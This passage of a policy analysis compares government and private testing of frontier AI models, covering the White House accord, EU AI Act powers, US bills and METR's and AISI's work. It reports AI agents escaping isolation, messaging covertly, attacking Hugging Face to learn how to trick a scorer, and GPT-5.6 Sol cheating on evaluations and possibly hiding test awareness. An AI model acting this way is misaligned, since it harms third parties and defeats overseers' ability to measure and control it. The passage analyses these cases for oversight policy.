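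On the evidence so far, the system worked as licensing for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had a model ready for the public and waited for the government to agree to its release. Anthropic released Fable 5 before the government intervened, so the system did not work as licensing in that case. In September a senior official said it was standard policy to review new frontier models before they went to partners. If companies now always wait for that review to finish, the system differs from licensing mainly because companies would know the rules under a licence. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both released several models since the summer, so the government has not used its influence to stop progress at the frontier.

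### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to have:

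- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release, with attention to hacking and to biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal
- an independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company that makes its own assessment of the controls
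- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

The companies must also make sure their models don't break into computer systems in ways nobody intended, as some models had done that summer. They agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

The outside auditor may be the most useful part, because it would look at how a company manages risk over months or years, while an institute often sees one model for a few weeks. But an auditor can find that a company's controls work well without learning much about a particular model. The company may also choose and pay the auditor, which could make the auditor reluctant to criticise it.

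The accord creates no new legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. None of the four commitments gives a government institute access to a model or requires companies to wait for the auditor before launching one. The signatories accepted, however, that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### What the law allows

The European Union has the strongest powers already in force. Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have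 until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, can demand documents and information under Article 91 of the Act. If these are not enough to judge whether a company is following the rules, or if the office needs to investigate a serious risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

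These powers suit a model already on the market much better than one about to launch. The Act doesn't require developers to get approval before release, and the AI Office normally evaluates a model under Article 92 in response to a concern rather than an upcoming launch. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promise to send the office a report on a new model's risks at around the time they release it, which leaves the office little time to run its own tests beforehand. The threat of withdrawal could still make a developer more careful before release, since losing the European market would cost far more than a short delay.

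Britain has no equivalent. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, and the government said in the King's Speech that July that it would seek to legislate. More than two years later, Britain has no such law. The international principles and cabinet committee that Burnham announced in November 2026 would not by themselves let AISI demand a model or let a minister stop its release. If AISI found something alarming before a launch, ministers could ask the company to wait and could warn the public, but the company could still release the model.

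In the United States, Congress is considering several ways to write testing into law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, compared three major proposals on 4 December 2026. None of the three has become law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

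Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the lightest of the three proposals because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create an explicit licensing system by requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others, and let the government limit how quickly models' abilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

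| Arrangement | Who tests | Is access compulsory? | Who can block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States, now** | The NSA and partner agencies for hacking; CAISSI under voluntary agreements | No | No agency has a general power, but the Commerce Department has used export controls to restrict models |
| **White House accord** | The company's own staff and an outside auditor | No | The company |
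| **Britain, now** | AISI | No | The company |
| **EU AI Act** | The AI Office or experts it appoints | Yes, when the office requests it under the Act | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |
| **FRONTIER Act** (proposed) | Evaluations under a new Commerce regulator | The bill provides for evaluations but sets no binding safety standards | The government, if a model is dangerous |
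| **MONITOR Act** (proposed) | Evaluations under a new Commerce regulator | In effect yes, because a release would need approval | The government, by refusing approval |
| **SAFE AI Act** (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes | The government, if a model is dangerous |

A fourth bill, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, would keep the current testers but replace the order's voluntary access with a compulsory NSA review, backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). This would stop a developer with a dangerous model from refusing testing. It would also give even more power to an intelligence agency that wants to use the models it judges, whereas the other three proposals put the regulator in a civilian department.

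Any American approval system would probably face a court challenge. Judges expect Congress to give clear authority for a power this important, which is one reason an executive order is a weak foundation for licensing. A developer could also argue that a ban on releasing a model restricts free speech. American courts have sometimes allowed officials to review material before its release, but have wanted safeguards such as a quick decision and prompt access to a judge. The Center for American Progress asks for similar protections. It wants the power to restrict a model to be temporary, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. The current system gives developers none of these protections, although a company close to launch may care more about fast approval than about its right to sue.

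## What a government tester adds to private testers

The White House accord asks AI companies to let an outside auditor or evaluator examine their safety controls, but the outsider doesn't have to be a government. Several private testers (organisations outside both government and the AI developers) already do this sort of work, so an AI institute has to offer something they can't.

### Outside testing and government testing

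People who defend government testing often conflate two arguments. The first is that an outsider can test a model directly, so nobody has to take the developer's word for what it can do, and that a government institute is well placed to do this. This is a good reason for outside testing, but a charity or university could also do the testing. The second argument has to show that a government can do something private testers can't, or can do it more reliably.

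Even the first argument is easy to overstate, because testers still depend on developers for much of what they know. When METR, the non-profit that devised the time-horizon method, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it received material that included OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. A tester can find out directly whether a model completes a task, but it usually has to ask the developer whether the task was in the training data and whether customers will get the same version of the model.

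### Private testers and their terms

METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own and studies whether companies could lose control of them. It doesn't charge companies for its assessments, though it accepts free use of their models. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That is seven times the yearly budget of CAISI, the American testing centre, though the commitments may cover several years.

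For the test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version with reduced safeguards, and the model's full written reasoning. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its summary that, as conditions of this access, it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the summary before publication.

METR also examines models that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on the risk that AI agents might get out of control inside the companies that built them. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access", which should let the team see far more than a tester who gets one finished model for a few weeks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators need expertise and independence,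 and shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic also works with the consultancy Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks.

SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, with OpenAI's biological filters switched off, and published its own report. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, also had early access to GPT-5.6. OpenAI's safety report on the model includes Apollo's tests for deliberate underperformance alongside two sets of tests by AISI. Readers of that report therefore get both the private and the government findings from OpenAI, the model's developer.

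A commercial tester paid by a developer may hope to be hired again, which creates a conflict of interest. The White House accord doesn't rule out such payments. METR avoids this problem, but it still needs companies to give it access.

So far METR has been willing to criticise AI developers. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI speeding up AI research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too loosely worded. Anthropic kept working with METR and gave it more access that autumn.

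The company's control over publication has affected some reviews more than others. Anthropic could have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Two weeks later, METR published a much deeper study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described these cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

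METR could still publish its overall conclusions and a table of the evidence it was and wasn't allowed to discuss. It could also disagree with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. This is more than the public learns from a classified government test. But readers have to trust METR on much of the evidence, as they would have to trust a government.

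Some critics don't think METR deserves that trust. SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Gyges was replying to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in September had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that the shared research centre where it works also hosts some of those people.

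The criticism about authority is the most important. A bank supervisor works for the state, and the bank can't end the supervision just because it dislikes a report. Amodei's comparison is therefore a better argument for government evaluators with legal powers than for private ones without them. Social ties are harder to avoid, since few people know how to test these models and AISI has also hired senior staff from AI companies.

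### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's tests broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much a private tester can learn and how much a company can control.

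OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that the attackers' most common motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. AISI found the same kind of mistake in some of its own runs that month.

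OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the main model in the attack was a prototype for internal research that OpenAI never intended to release. Testing that starts only when a product is nearly ready would not have covered this model and will miss others like it, whoever does the testing.

The three researchers agreed the terms with OpenAI on 29 July. They were to spend two days at the company, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all. OpenAI paid no fee but gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, which was less than 1% of the commitments METR had raised that year. METR depended on OpenAI mostly for access to the records.

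OpenAI also set the dates of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the records the researchers saw were from 7 July or later. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both fell outside the agreed scope.

The agreement allowed the researchers to answer seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already said an outside investigation should ask, such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. A government would want answers to those questions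 before deciding whether to let OpenAI resume such tests.

OpenAI gave the researchers about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and let them question nine of its staff in some depth. The researchers could not run the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. Many of the records were millions of tokens long, so the researchers relied heavily on other AI agents to read them. For much of this they used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been responsible for roughly 5% of the activity in the attack. METR found its AI helpers less reliable than human researchers and hard to check.

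OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the broad terms of the engagement. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so METR paraphrased other passages. METR changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. In a footnote, METR admitted that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had affected its judgement in drafting and editing, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

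That footnote is good evidence that the need for future access can influence a tester that takes no fee. METR deserves credit for disclosing it, and the report was still far more informative than no report would have been. METR also got better evidence by pressing for it. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much broader set, although it was free to refuse, and METR substantially revised its findings.

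METR and OpenAI both published their reports on 26 August. METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and had not agreed to check its claims. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed some information after both reports were out.

AISI or CAISI would have faced many of the same limits, because both rely on companies' consent and have no legal power to demand internal records. A government investigator with that power could have chosen the dates, asked about the safeguards and published without the company's approval.

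### What the testers found in GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol is useful for comparing government and private testers because AISI and at least four private organisations have tested it. The table shows some of their results.

| Tester | Type | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Government | Cheating in hacking tests | Attempted in 12.6% of 475 runs |
| AISI | Government | Its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy | Failed every run |
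| METR | Private | Long software tasks | 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR scored cheating |
| Irregular | Private | Individual tasks in simulated network attacks | Succeeded in 94% |
| SecureBio | Private | Biology relevant to misuse | Beat all earlier models on three measures |
| Apollo Research | Private | Deception and awareness of tests | Mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 |

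METR and AISI both found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, METR got the lower figure by counting cheating as failure and the higher one by counting it as success. The higher figure is about 24 times the lower one and is outside the range in which METR considers its test reliable. AISI's results show how often the model tried to cheat, while METR's show how badly cheating can distort a score. Because METR used software tasks and AISI used hacking tasks, their agreement is better evidence that the model cheats than two runs of the same test would be.

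The hacking results seem to conflict because the tests measured different things. Irregular gave Sol individual steps of an attack, while AISI asked it to carry out a whole attack on a network with stronger security. OpenAI similarly reported that Sol could find flaws and write parts of an attack but couldn't complete one against a well-protected target by itself. AISI's harder test later showed the gap between Sol and GPT-6 Astra far more clearly than Irregular's single-step tests, where Sol was already close to full marks.

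AISI consulted the NCSC before building its harder networks, so being part of government may have helped it build them. But a private company with enough money and skilled staff could also have built a hard test.

The private testers covered subjects on which AISI published less about this model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found the model highly capable on all its biological tests. Apollo's result is harder to interpret because Sol may have been worse than GPT-5.5 at noticing tests, or it may have noticed them without saying so in writing, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* pointed out.

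METR also published sooner than AISI. Its summary appeared on 26 June, the day OpenAI began the limited release, while AISI published its cheating study on 21 July. OpenAI did include some of AISI's other tests in its safety report on the model. On the public evidence, private testers supplied much of what customers could learn about Sol at its launch, though governments may have learned more in private.

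### When a second tester helps

Government and private testers are most useful together if they miss different dangers. If each of two testers misses a real danger 30% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If they use the same methods and get the same access, they may miss the same dangers, and the chance can be as high as 30%, the same as with one tester.

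Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Let *p* be the chance that each tester misses a danger, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, with 0 for independent mistakes and 1 for identical ones. The chance that both miss it is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.3, this is 0.09 + 0.21*ρ*. Out of 100 dangerous models, one tester would wrongly pass 30 on average. Adding a second tester would reduce this to 9 if their mistakes were independent, but only to 19.5 if the correlation were 0.5.

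These figures are invented, because nobody knows how often real testers miss a danger. But there are good reasons to expect some correlation between testers' misses. AISI borrowed its time-horizon method from METR and gives away its own testing software. Testers often have to work in the same short period before a launch, with a model from the same developer. If the developer sends everyone an early version that is worse at hacking than the final one, they could all underestimate the final version. A model that deliberately underperforms might also fool several testers in the same way.

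A government could reduce the overlap by writing secret tasks based on intelligence about real attackers. It could also ask for different access, or spend its time on risks that private testers neglect. In 2024, the AI Security Institute already aimed to focus on subjects where government had special expertise and to avoid duplicating other people's work. Some overlap is still useful, because testers can only check each other's results if they test some of the same things.

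A second tester also adds false alarms. If each tester wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, and their mistakes are independent, together they will flag 19%. A government that delayed a release whenever either tester flagged a model would therefore delay nearly twice as many harmless models as with one tester. It would do better to treat the first flag as a reason for further tests.

### Secret knowledge and independence from developers

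A government tester's knowledge of classified threats is the advantage that private testers would find hardest to copy. It matters most for judging how much a model would add to what hostile states can already do. Secret intelligence is much less important for studying whether a model cheats or exaggerates its success, and METR and Apollo can do excellent work on those questions without it.

There is little evidence that classified knowledge has improved tests, partly because the best examples would be secret. AISI's work with the NCSC on harder networks is the clearest public case, but AISI hasn't shown how much the advice changed its results. The need for secrecy is a reason to involve the government, but not to have civil servants run every test, because the government could give some of the information to cleared private testers.

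Anyone who tests unreleased models is a tempting target for attackers. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR and used a substantial amount of METR's credit for running public models. In May, others searched its systems for weaknesses and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believed that neither group got any sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A government institute can get help from its cyber agency, as AISI did from the NCSC after its containment failure, but that failure shows that government testers aren't necessarily careful.

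AISI and CAISI are publicly funded, so they don't depend on developers to hire them again or on donors to like their reports. But they still need access to models, which public funding doesn't guarantee. In September 2026 the White House asked companies to hold new models back from AISI. METR, a private American tester, had an advantage over the foreign government's institute in this case. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release and published a summary on 22 September, the day Anthropic launched the model.

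Governments also have their own interests. The American government wants its companies to stay ahead of China, and the British government wants AI companies to invest in Britain. A minister may not want to hear that a favoured company's model is dangerous. Publicly funded testers face different pressures from private ones, so having both gives some protection, as long as each can publish when it disagrees with the other. METR has agreed to review AISI's July incident, which makes it a check on a government tester as well as on companies.

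### Warning other agencies and lasting for years

A government tester's most practical advantage is that it can warn people who need to act. AISI's results for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra both led to official warnings to British organisations, though only after the companies had announced the models. But AISI can privately tell national security officials about an unreleased model.

METR's rules make it difficult for a private tester to warn people at risk from a model. METR (2026) divides sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers working on an unreleased model may know about it, and they refer to it by a code name. These rules protect the developer and make it more willing to share the model. But if the researchers found that the model could break into hospital networks, they might not be free to tell the hospitals without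 the developer's permission. Even if they called, a hospital manager would have no particular reason to believe them.

Contracts could solve part of this problem. A developer could agree in advance that a private tester may report a severe danger to a named government office, which would then decide whom to warn. METR already works with AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office, so the necessary contacts exist. The government would still have to act on the warning, which is a strong reason for it to employ people who understand test results.

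Continuity is another supposed advantage, because a permanent public body can test models the same way for years and retain what it learns. AISI's record supports this claim. It has tested models since 2023, and its long series of results on hacking tests let it notice when progress accelerated. CAISI has had much less continuity, with changes of leader, name and purpose.

METR has existed for about as long as either institute. It took its current name in December 2023, a month after AISI opened, and its time-horizon measurements have become a standard that AISI uses. Government testers can lose a minister's support just as private testers can lose their funding, and neither institute has much protection from a new government that wants to close it or change its work. Continuity therefore depends more on secure funding and a clear legal duty than on who employs the testers.

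### Objections to government testers

Political control is the most serious objection to the American centre at present, because its officials now reportedly answer informally to the White House. The centre also has no permanent leader, and its acting director has another agency to run. A director with a fixed term could more easily resist pressure to soften a finding.

The Associated Press report of this arrangement, which ABC News carried on 8 November 2026, relied on unnamed sources and didn't describe any case of the White House changing a finding. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. The closer connection might help test results reach people with power, but senior officials can read them without supervising the testers. The centre has also stopped publishing most of its reports, which makes it much harder for outsiders to tell whether the new arrangement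 is harmless.

AISI is part of a government department too, so it isn't free from political control. In December 2025, ministers exaggerated its findings on laboratory work and safeguards. But AISI had published a more careful account, so readers could compare the two. It also published an embarrassing report about its own failed containment. Regular publication makes political interference easier to spot, though it doesn't remove the pressure.

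A second objection is that government testers have too few staff. CAISI has to cover hacking, weapons and foreign models on $10 million a year. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more money and support, which suggests that at least one large developer wants a capable government tester. Private testers are short of staff too. Three people had to make sense of more than a thousand long records at OpenAI, and SE Gyges doubts that METR has enough staff for its work at Anthropic.

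One way to cope is to test in stages. In 2024 AISI planned to begin with automated tests that take a few days, with one to two weeks for the whole process. If the tests gave a worrying or surprising result, testers would try new attacks and study individual cases. The models that looked most dangerous would get several weeks of work by experts, perhaps including studies with human volunteers. This lets a small team concentrate on the models that matter most. But AISI admitted that the quick tests are less accurate, and a model that wrongly passes the first stage may never reach the others.

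A third objection is that a government test can make people feel safer than they should. One article was headlined *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway* (Callahan, 2026). The government had allowed a launch, which is not the same as finding the model safe, but many readers would not notice the difference. AISI has always denied that it certifies models, and it could reduce the confusion further by listing what it didn't test at the top of every report. Companies should also stop presenting a government test as approval.

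Private testing can mislead people in the same way. A company could boast that METR has people inside its offices even if it later removes most of their evidence from the public report. But a government's name probably carries more weight with the public, so a government tester has a greater duty to explain the limits of its work.

### An outside assessor for the NSA's benchmark

The classified American benchmark has several of these problems. Under the June executive order, the director of the NSA helps set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and also decides which models have reached it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that giving one agency both jobs weakens the scheme, because no qualified outsider can catch the agency's mistakes.

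The Federation, a research and policy organisation, proposes using federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres work for the government under long-term agreements. Its examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a security centre run by MITRE. They have secure buildings and experience of both AI and cyber security. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

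Under the proposal, the Defense Department would choose qualified centres to check the evaluations, and the government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation compares this with FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud-computing services for federal use. It accepts that adding another assessor would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have suitable staff and contracts.

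This proposal addresses the problem of developers' money well and would let people outside the NSA see secret evidence. It does less about the NSA's own conflict of interest, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already pays for much of their work. A centre that depends on defence contracts might hesitate to contradict a defence agency, just as METR worried about its relationship with OpenAI. The proposal would work better if a civilian body such as NIST chose the assessors and received their reports at the same time as the NSA.

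The Federation also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get powerful models before everyone else. The criteria would be based on what an organisation does. For example, a company that maintains software used by thousands of hospitals could qualify because its repairs would protect all of them. The government could publish the criteria without giving attackers a list of partners, and a rejected company would have some basis for asking why.

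An outside assessor could be useful even without the power to overrule the NSA. If the two disagreed about a model, the government could announce that they disagreed and keep the details secret. Congress would then know which cases to ask about in a closed hearing.
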